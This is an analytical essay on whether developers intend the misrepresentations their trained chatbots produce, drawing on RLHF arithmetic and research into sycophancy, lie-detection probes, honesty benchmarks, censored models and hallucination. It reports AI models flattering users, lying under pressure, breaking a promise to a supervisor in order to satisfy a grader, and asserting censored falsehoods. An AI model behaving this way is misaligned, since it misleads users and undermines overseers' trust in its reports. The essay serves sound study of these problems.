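# Whether developers supply the intention behind a trained model's misrepresentations

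## What does it mean to say that the developer, and not the model, is the deceiver?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give answers that conflict with information researchers can find inside the models. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether such an answer is deception. On the standard definition, deception requires somebody who intends to mislead, and there is no agreement that a language model can intend anything. One response is to attribute the intention to the developer, meaning the people who design, train and release the model. On that view, the developer deceives users through the chatbot, roughly as a forger deceives a reader through a forged letter.

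In a hypothetical case, a company sells a tutoring chatbot to schools. Its developer trained the chatbot on user ratings, and students tend to rate praise highly. One student pastes in an essay and asks whether it is good. An internal state of the model, which researchers could measure, represents the essay as weak, but the chatbot answers that it is excellent. The student believes the answer and hands in the essay unrevised. She now holds a false belief, and the question is whether anyone deceived her and, if so, who.

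### What happens inside the tutor

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes how the text determines the model's internal state, the state determines the scores, and a selection rule picks a token, which is added to the text before the process repeats. The model acquires this ability by learning to predict the next word in huge collections of human writing. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, explains that developers then usually fine-tune it with human feedback to make it a helpful conversation partner and to suppress toxic output. People rate the model's answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of answer they liked more probable.

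If users reward praise, training on their ratings pushes the model to praise even weak essays, without anyone having to write a rule telling it to. This push towards answers that score well can be called reward pressure. One of its results is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, usually called sycophancy.

An internal representation is a state of the model that carries information about something. To read one, researchers record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* describes a common method. Researchers give the model many statements, some true and some false, and train a probe, a second and much simpler model, to predict from the activations alone which statements were true. For the tutor, they would use essays that teachers had already marked.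 If the probe could then sort new essays into weak and strong, they would have some reason to say that the model represents essay quality.

Such a state may not be a belief, however. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes looking for mismatches between a model's "beliefs" and its outputs as a key strategy in lie detection. Thormann reports four conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein place on calling a representation a belief: it should be mostly accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, take a similar form across subjects, and be used by the model in producing answers. A state that a probe can read but that plays no part in the output would fail the last condition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a looser test, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a believer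 helps predict what it does. Even that test is hard to apply to language models, because a change of context easily alters their apparent beliefs and because they readily take a description of a situation as a cue for role-play.

It is safer to call the tutor's answer a misrepresentation, meaning an output that conveys something that conflicts with the model's internal representation, because the term doesn't imply that anyone believed or intended anything.

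### The developer answer

James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, states the view plainly in Esther Shein's article for Communications of the ACM, *Would AI Lie to You?* He defines lying as intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it, and argues that a generative AI system cannot lie because it has no intentions. When a system withholds information, he says, the developer or "the corporate entity" has built it to leave that information out, and "it's not the AI model making the decisions".

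Hendler's example suits the claim that the developer is the deceiver, because somebody wanted a particular piece of information kept secret and built the system accordingly, so its behaviour matches that decision exactly. By contrast, nobody at the tutoring company decided that this essay should receive praise or, as far as the story goes, that weak essays in general should.

Tarsney identifies when human intentions can stand in for a machine's. If scammers use a language model to write phishing emails, the scammers' intent is enough to make the emails deceptive. If a model invents a slander about a real person, the falsehood reflects no human's intent to deceive. A political campaign that sends out messages written individually by a model falls in between, since some of the messages may mislead voters without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting it. The tutor looks more like the campaign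 than the scam, except that the company also chose the training.

### Lying and deceiving

In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Edwin Mahon surveys the competing definitions. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

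Lying and deceiving differ in several ways. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception has to succeed, so a student who doesn't believe insincere praise hasn't been deceived. Deception also doesn't require a statement, since someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag to make him think the house will be empty. And some philosophers, including Roy Sorensen and Don Fallis, drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying so that it covers bald-faced lies that everyone sees through. They still require the speaker to disbelieve what he says.

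Someone can be the deceiver even if a machine delivers the falsehood. Mahon allows that a person can lie to others through an intermediary that is not a person, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. But the customer at the cash machine chooses the false answer, whereas the tutor's developer has never seen the essay and so did not choose the false statement about it.

The traditional definition seems to rule out the developer as the deceiver, because a developer with no opinion of the essay cannot believe the praise to be false. Thomas Carson's revision of the definition, which Mahon's encyclopedia entry also covers, removes this obstacle. Suppose Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. Carson counts this as deception because the deceiver must intentionally cause the false belief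 and must not believe it to be true, but need not believe it to be false. A developer could be in Michael's position towards thousands of essays. But Carson's definition still requires intention. Michael means Gertrude to believe that the bridge is safe, and somebody at the company would have to mean students to believe the chatbot's praise, whatever the quality of their work.

### Definitions that require no intention

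A minority of philosophers hold that people can deceive inadvertently. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count as deception any case in which one person causes or allows another to gain or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul takes her to mean C. S. Lewis. Steffi has deceived Paul on Chisholm and Feehan's definition, though many other philosophers would say that she merely misled him. The developer also deceives the student on this definition, but every user whose rating helped to cause the false praise shares in the deception, so the definition doesn't single out the developer.

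Writers on AI often leave intention out of their definitions of deception so that they can describe a danger without first settling whether machines have minds. Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues' *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), explicitly sets intentions aside and asks whether a system's signals lead the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system.

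Tarsney goes furthest, with a definition that doesn't refer to the mental states of the machine, its developers or its users. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, that is, if she were given all the available relevant information and enough time to think. If the student had the marking criteria, some sample essays and an afternoon to think, she would presumably see that her essay is weak. The chatbot's praise moved her away from that belief, so by this definition it was deceptive, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

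Thormann objects that definitions of this kind cannot reliably distinguish deception from error. A model trained on forum posts that wrongly report the existence of a seahorse emoji might represent the claim as true, repeat it to a user and link to one of the posts. Its statement would be deceptive by Tarsney's test, although the model only passed on its own mistake. Similarly, if a second tutor's internal state wrongly marked the weak essay as strong, its praise would count as deceptive, like the first tutor's. The mismatch between internal representation and output, which made the first tutor's case look like deception, would make no difference to the result. This matters a good deal for anyone who wants to know whether there was a deceiver, but less for Tarsney's purpose of setting a standard that protects users.

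A definition of deception can also exclude mistakes without requiring intention. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, proposes that behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to. Biologists already talk this way about a snake that plays dead.

Judith Simon, a philosopher of technology, drops the requirement that deception be intentional and explicitly applies this to developers. In the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, Simon compares the legal ideas of disparate treatment, which requires an intention to discriminate, and disparate impact, which requires only that a practice have unequal effects. Treating deception like disparate impact makes it easier to hold AI companies responsible, including for negligence. Hendler keeps the requirement of intent and attributes the intention to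 people, while Simon thinks their responsibility should not depend on it. A company could be to blame for the student's false belief without having intended it, but on the traditional definition it would not have deceived her.

### Two accounts of self-deception

The tutor could also be described as a model that deceives itself. It carries the information "weak" but produces the answer "excellent", somewhat like a person who half knows the truth and avoids it. Whether this description fits depends on what self-deception is, and philosophers divide into two main camps on that question.

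The intentionalist account models self-deception on one person's deceiving another. The self-deceiver intends to bring about her own false or unwarranted belief. In the traditional version she does so while knowing the truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that follow. She must believe a thing and its opposite at once, and she must trick herself in a way that works only if she is unaware of it. Intentionalists respond by dividing the person. Some divide the mind into parts, one of which deceives the other. Others spread the process over time. For example, an official destroys the records of his crime and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget, and a year later the forged evidence convinces him of his innocence. His original plan separates him from someone with a bad memory. Intentionalism therefore requires someone whose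 intention makes a false belief a case of deception, and in self-deception that person must be the self-deceiver.

On the deflationary account, self-deception requires only a belief biased by motivation. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Allison wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties, and so misreads the evidence that she does. Alfred Mele lists conditions that are together sufficient for entering self-deception. The central ones are that the belief is false, the person treats the relevant data in a motivationally biased way, this treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and the data she has favour the opposite conclusion. Mele later added that she consciously sees a significant chance of being wrong and mistakes her reasoning for properly directed reflection, but none of his conditions includes an intention to deceive.

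The middle positions do not require an intention to deceive either. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, argues that self-deceivers mislead themselves through their own intentional actions, but without intending to deceive themselves. Krstić objects that deflationary accounts turn self-deception into a mere mistake, and proposes instead that the self-deceiver's behaviour has the function of misleading and does mislead her. Krstić's view allows for an intention but does not require one. So of the two main accounts, only the intentionalist one leaves a gap when there is no intender.

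### The argument in steps

Written out, the developer answer runs as follows.

1. Deception needs an intender.
2. The developer chose the model's training for a goal.
3. That goal includes misleading someone.
4. The model's output carries that goal.
5. The developer, as an individual or as a group, has the states that deception requires.
6. If the deceiver is distinct from the model, the model is not deceiving itself.

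Conclusion: the developer deceives.

Premise 2 is hardly in doubt for the tutor, since the company trained on ratings to sell a product that students like. It is much harder to get from premise 2 to premise 3, because a developer might expect some false praise without aiming at it, just as a dentist expects the drill to hurt but does not drill in order to hurt.

Premise 4 has to connect the developer's goal to a sentence the model produces months later, about an essay nobody at the developer has read. Shkolnikov offers a comparison that seems to help. When a person reads out a misleading script on instruction, the listener is deceived, but the deceptive strategy comes from the script and not from the reader. Shkolnikov treats training data, like prompts, as a possible outside source of such a strategy. Yet Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires the system itself to intend to mislead,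 even where somebody else supplied the objective. Tracing an aim back to the developer does not by itself make the developer the one who intends to mislead.

The division of labour is a problem for premise 5. One employee may know that flattery gets higher ratings, another may set the sales target, and a third may approve the release, so that no single person meets all the conditions for deception.

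The conclusion does not depend on premise 6, which is there to rule out the competing description, self-deception by the model. Premise 6 holds on the intentionalist account, where deceiver and deceived must be the same. On a deflationary account, the developer's intentions are irrelevant, and self-deception depends on whether the model has anything like a motive and a biased belief. The other premises don't show that the model isn't also a deceiver, because two parties can deceive the same victim. Hendler bases the claim that the model is not a deceiver on a separate premise, that AI systems have no intentions at all.

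Three rival answers remain. The first is that the model intends the misrepresentation. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The second is that the purpose lies in the training process, which selects misleading answers much as natural selection favoured the snake that plays dead. The third is that nobody intends the misrepresentation. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a machine that tosses two coins, one to determine whether it will trade on insider information and one to determine whether it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of the runs, the machine trades and does not admit it, which looks like deceit although nothing selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. The tutor is different because training favoured praise for its effect on the people giving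 the ratings. Someone who says that nobody deceived the student has to argue that this kind of selection, even with a company in charge of it, falls short of an intention to mislead her.

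## How does training pull a model's answers away from what it represents?

Suppose the tutoring company collects its ratings as comparisons. A student sees two replies to an essay, one praising it and one listing its faults, and picks the reply she prefers. Students choose the praise in 70 of every 100 comparisons.

### From a preference to a habit

Developers commonly turn votes like these into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each reply a score, called its reward, and assumes that the odds of one reply beating another equal *e* raised to the difference between their rewards. Praise beats criticism at odds of 70 to 30, so the reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Developers then usually train a separate model to predict rewards, which lets them score large numbers of new replies without collecting more votes.

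Next, the developer adjusts the tutor so that it earns more reward. Pushed without limit, the tutor would always give the highest-scoring reply, and it might drift into strange text that happened to score well. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number called β sets the weight of that penalty. If *p* is the trained tutor's probability of praising and *p*₀ the original one, training tries to maximise

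*p* × reward(praise) + (1 − *p*) × reward(criticism) − β × [*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of *p*:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × exp(reward gap/β).

With more than two possible replies the same rule holds: each reply's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the original model praised weak essays 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the developer sets β at 0.25. The multiplier is then exp(0.85/0.25), or about 30, which raises the odds of praise to about 3.3 to 1 and its probability to about 77%. The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the tutor would praise weak essays about 21% of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

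The raters compared replies to other essays, the reward reflects which replies they liked, and β reflects how far the developer let the model move. No step in the calculation involves this student's essay or any falsehood. The same push applies to strong essays, so if the original model praised them 60% of the time, the trained one praises them about 98% of the time. In a class where half the essays are strong, a student praised by the original model could be 86% sure her essay was strong. After training, she could be only 56% sure.

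This assumes that raters like praise just as much when the essay is weak. If they marked down undeserved praise, the reward gap for weak essays would shrink or reverse, and if it reversed, training would push towards criticism. But students who need a tutor to tell them whether an essay is good are unlikely to recognize undeserved praise.

The formula also has no term for the tutor's internal state. Training alters numbers throughout the model, so it could erase the representation of essay quality along with the criticism. The tutor would then be wrong about the essay, but its praise would no longer conflict with its internal state. Whether such representations survive training is an empirical question.

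### Comparing answers with internal states

The experiment closest to the tutor takes place in a simulated shop. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an AI assistant help customers choose among three products. They varied the assistant's private information about the cheapest product across three types of scenario, with 1,200 scenarios of each type. The information indicated that the product had the feature the customer wanted, indicated that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning on feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

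| What the assistant's information included | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the product lacked the feature, the odds of a false claim rose about sixteenfold, a change of the same order as in the tutor's arithmetic. User satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the trained model's replies getting the top rating, a 48% increase.

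To test whether the model had lost track of the facts, the researchers asked it the same question in multiple-choice form and took the probability of the first token of its reply as its "internal belief". They then computed a "Bullshit Index", which is one minus the absolute correlation between that belief and the model's claims to customers. The index is near 0 when claims closely track beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score near 0, because its claims would still be strongly correlated with its beliefs. After training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. Similarly, the tutor's praise became less informative but did not become a reliable sign of a bad essay.

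Because the comparison holds the scenario fixed, it is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction changes what a model claims, but weaker evidence about what the model represents. The answer to a multiple-choice question is another output, and training that rewarded sales talk may not have changed it. The product's details were also in the text the model received, so a correct answer might show only that the model could still look them up. And where that text didn't settle whether the product had the feature, the assistant's claim went beyond its information but didn't contradict a stored fact.

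Probes don't need a second answer from the model because they read its activations directly. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested them on a game in which the model's instructions contained a secret value, 0 or 1. Training rewarded the model for reporting the value truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". One trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9B answered falsely on every rival trial tested. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together still recovered the true value perfectly on new rival trials, with an AUROC of 1.000, where 0.5 is chance.

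A probe fitted only on ally trials scored 0.006 on the same activations. Jayabahu attributes this to the fitting data rather than to the model hiding or inverting the truth. The true value and the rewarded answer are always the same with allies, so the fitting data do not show which of the two the probe has learned to read. They are always opposite with rivals, so a probe that reads the rewarded answer will get the truth wrong nearly every time. Researchers who fit a lie detector only on honest conversations risk the same mistake.

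The probe recovered the secret value perfectly, but the value was in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the input. When Jayabahu made the model infer the value, none of the trained or instructed versions deceived reliably. The study also tested only whether the information was present, not whether the model used it, and use is one of the conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein place on belief. The tutor's case is harder because the prompt would not include the fact that the essay is weak, so the model would have to infer it.

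Ordinary post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to leave at least some internal information readable. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) examined released open models as they read sequences produced by a hidden random process. It used probes to read the models' "belief state", a running estimate of which condition the process is in. It reports that post-training changed how well the probes could read this estimate by at most 0.05 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. A belief state isn't a belief about essays or products, so the result is evidence only by analogy that factual representations survive post-training.

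Other studies look for sycophancy itself in a model's activations. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes on two open models separated sycophantic from other cases with scores above 0.90. In Gemma, a probe trained on flattery about facts worked nearly as well on flattery about opinions, but in Llama the score fell by 0.22 to 0.30. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used a reasoning model's activations to predict, sentence by sentence, how strongly the model leaned towards a user's wrong answer. Both results show that something inside the model tracks its agreement with the user. But that could be a state like "this user wants a yes", which might exist even in a model that does not represent the right answer. To establish a misrepresentation, researchers would have to detect the flattery and also find how the model represents the matter it flattered the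 user about.

### Asking the model twice

Many developers keep their models' activations private, so outsiders often have to rely on the models' answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote more than 1,500 scenarios that pressured a model to state something false, for instance in a press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. They took the neutral answers as the model's belief if those answers agreed. They counted a definite statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, but did not count evasions or inconsistent beliefs as lies.

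Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Larger models got more facts right but were not more honest. In a check on GPT-4o, the researchers followed up its answers with a question meant to remove the pressure. The model's reports of having lied matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases.

These models are old by now, so their rates are little guide to current ones. The method is still useful, mainly because it separates dishonesty from ignorance. But the pressure in MASK comes from the prompt. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request may just be doing as its user asks, whereas the tutor flatters a student who asked for an honest opinion. Ren and colleagues also include intent to mislead in their definition of a lie, but they built that intent into the scenarios and didn't test whether the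 models had it.

Shkolnikov uses a guessing game to illustrate a more basic problem with reading beliefs from answers. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model outputs 7. Suppose researchers replay the game many times, with no randomness until the final answer. The model's state is identical in every replay up to that point, yet the answers can include any number from 1 to 10, so no particular number can have been fixed beforehand. The question gave the model new text to process, and the answer came from the new state.

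The objection is strongest against follow-up questions such as "did you lie just now?". It is weaker against MASK's neutral questions, because consistent answers to several of them suggest that the model handles a fact in a stable way. Those answers still do not show that the information was active when the model wrote its false statement. A better test would combine the approaches by finding the information in the activations while the model is giving the false answer, then altering it to see whether the answer changes.

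### Learning what the grader wants

The tutor in the calculation flatters because training made flattery more probable. It doesn't need to represent raters or rewards to do this. A more capable model might learn something more general, which is to work out what its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) rewards and then supply it. The two kinds of model could give identical answers throughout training.

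Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of one long run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that described what o3's grader rewarded and what another party preferred. For example, one set might describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI executives who insist on double ones. They then trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

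The researchers had to give the parties conflicting preferences. In early trials, they taught models only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please users.

On 14 sets of coding tasks, when documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. When the documents set two of those three against each other, behaviour changed comparatively little over the training run. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at taking in the documents.

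A further test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, but 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

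The 87% figure was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents. Teaching it that the grader rewarded task completion therefore hardly changed its behavior, while teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty changed it greatly. The model may already have been behaving as though its grader rewarded only results. The researchers suspect that the documents' frequent discussion of honesty also made both versions somewhat more honest in general. That would make comparisons with the starting rate less reliable, but it would not affect the gap between the two conditions.

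In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as serious failures, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and called its own plan "explicit deception". It then made the promise and broke it. This is a clearer example than the shop assistant of output that conflicts with something the model represents at the time, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces a model's actions. Tests by Anthropic, which Højmark and colleagues cite, give stronger evidence of what does. When Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour shifted and its training reward fell, so the representation was influencing its behaviour.

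The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and OpenAI did not sell the late version as a product. But they show that reward can teach a model more than a fixed habit. In a case like the tutor's, the developer would supply the reward and the model would judge how to get it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy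 in check".

The tutor's arithmetic shows how that can happen. If one signal gives a higher reward for criticising weak essays and another gives a higher reward for praising them, the overall reward gap depends on their weights. A small shift in weight can turn a slight advantage for criticism into an advantage for praise, and training then multiplies the odds of praise.

The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, though none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

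*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Several candidate versions had reached A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which the article describes as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures and chose HH.

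The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about changes in tone and style. If the newspaper's sources are right, at least some staff had identified the sycophancy before release. How much that matters depends on whether anyone intended the flattery or merely expected it, but a warning that the model was "sycophantic" would reveal much more about what the company knew than a warning that it seemed "slightly off".

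The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained the problem publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

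The restored version, known inside the company as GG, also had this problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The episode is very strong evidence of reward pressure in a commercial product, since the company itself traced the change to its reward signals. It is much weaker evidence of misrepresentation, because neither OpenAI's statements nor the newspaper's investigation reports any measurement of what HH represented while it was flattering people. "Disingenuous" suggests that the model's assessment of the soggy cereal cafe was lower than the one it gave, but the word describes how the replies read to people. HH may have had a lower assessment than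 it expressed, as the tutor does by stipulation, or training may have changed its assessments too.

### Censored facts

Politically censored models offer better evidence that the relevant knowledge is present. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open models that Chinese developers train to censor sensitive subjects. The models often refuse, change the subject or assert falsehoods when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about Uyghur traditions, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models said that the government had always protected them.

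The same models sometimes answer such questions correctly. Casademunt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge and that training suppresses it. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, asked Qwen3-32B each one five times and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used 90 of those in the main tests and checked replies against more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model's answers.

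An occasional correct answer is decent evidence that the information is somewhere in the model, because a model is unlikely to produce specific names, symbols and events by luck. But it doesn't show that the information was active each time the model produced a falsehood. A model that learned from both censored and uncensored writing might sometimes continue one account and sometimes the other, without any internal state that marks one of them as true. The researchers also chose questions that the models had answered inaccurately, and preferred those with mixed replies to those the models always refused. The frequency of falsehoods in the test therefore doesn't show how often these models assert them in general.

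*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by comparing the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes out before answering with the final answer in the same response. For 99 frequently censored topics, the audit counted how many words related to the prompt appeared in each. In nearly all cases the reasoning contained significantly more, so the model had mentioned the sensitive material shortly before giving an answer that left it out. These counts are crude, because a long chain of reasoning will repeat the question's words more often than a short answer, and repeating "Hong Kong protests" is different from stating what happened there. The audit also mainly measures omission, and a reply that leaves out a fact may mislead the reader but need not convey anything false.

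Censorship is closer to Hendler's case of withheld information than to the tutor's flattery, because the developer chose the subject matter, even if no one at the company reads the individual answers.

### Guessing

Confident guessing is perhaps the most common case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

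Some errors of this kind arise before any human feedback. A model that learns to imitate text can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern, because there is none. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model at this stage should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that the errors persist through later training because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

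The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that scoreboards based on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. Benchmarks therefore affect models partly through developers, who keep the training methods that raise scores. The article's example is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22%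 right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but if each error subtracted one point, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model would score −4.

When a model guesses a person's birthday, the guess need not conflict with any fact the model represents, because the model may have no birthday stored. But a confident tone can misrepresent the model's uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's activations carry signals of how likely it is to be right, so the model may well have an internal state that the tone contradicts. SimpleQA's scores cannot distinguish guesses that misrepresent uncertainty in this way from honest mistakes.

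## Do developers intend the misrepresentations that their training produces?

The tutoring company trained its chatbot on ratings to sell it, and some students now believe that their weak essays are excellent. The developer answer is correct only if the company meant them to believe this. If the company only expected it, or never thought about it, premise 3 is doubtful.

### One action, several descriptions

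A person usually does many things at once and means only some of them. The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man works a pump to fill a house's water supply, and the water is poisoned. In the retelling in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, he may also be clicking out a steady rhythm and casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him. These are all true descriptions of one action. He means to pump the water but probably doesn't mean to cast the shadow, so an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions.

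Anscombe also gives a test for the further purpose behind an action. If someone does one thing so that another will happen, he can't accept that the second thing won't happen and still claim that purpose. Suppose the man at the pump wants to kill the people in the house. If he comes to accept that the water won't harm them, he can no longer say he is pumping to poison them. A hired man who knew about the poison but came for the wages could accept this too and go on pumping for the same reason.

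The company's training run also has several true descriptions. It fits the tutor to ratings, makes praise more probable, makes praise less informative and leaves some students with false beliefs. If an engineer told the company that the training would please students without misleading any of them, it would presumably be glad and carry on, but it would have no reason to continue if she said the training would not help sales. By Anscombe's test, the company trains the tutor in order to sell it and not in order to mislead anyone.

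But this result depends on the engineer's assurance that students will be pleased either way. Perhaps the only way to please a student with a weak essay is to tell her that it is strong. Her false belief would then be a means to the sale, and people intend the means they choose as well as their ends.

### The two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman, quoted in Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, uses two imaginary pilots to distinguish means from side effects. Terror Bomber bombs a school to weaken the enemy by killing the children inside and terrifying the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant to weaken the enemy, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door. He has worried about the children and decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Both pilots know that the children will die, but Terror Bomber intends their deaths as a means,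 while Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect.

Bratman points to three marks of an intended result. First, Terror Bomber has to work out how to bring it about, including what time of day to attack and which bombs to use. Second, he rules out conflicting plans, so he won't order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Third, he adjusts his actions to secure the result. If he learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he takes his bombs there. Strategic Bomber doesn't need to work out how to kill the children, wouldn't reject a plan because it would lead to their evacuation, and wouldn't follow them if they moved.

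Investigators could look for the same signs at the tutoring company. If the company meant students to overrate weak essays, somebody there would have considered how to make undeserved praise convincing. The company would turn down a feature that showed teachers' marks beside the tutor's comments, because students would stop believing the praise. If students learned to discount the word "excellent", somebody would look for wording they still trusted.

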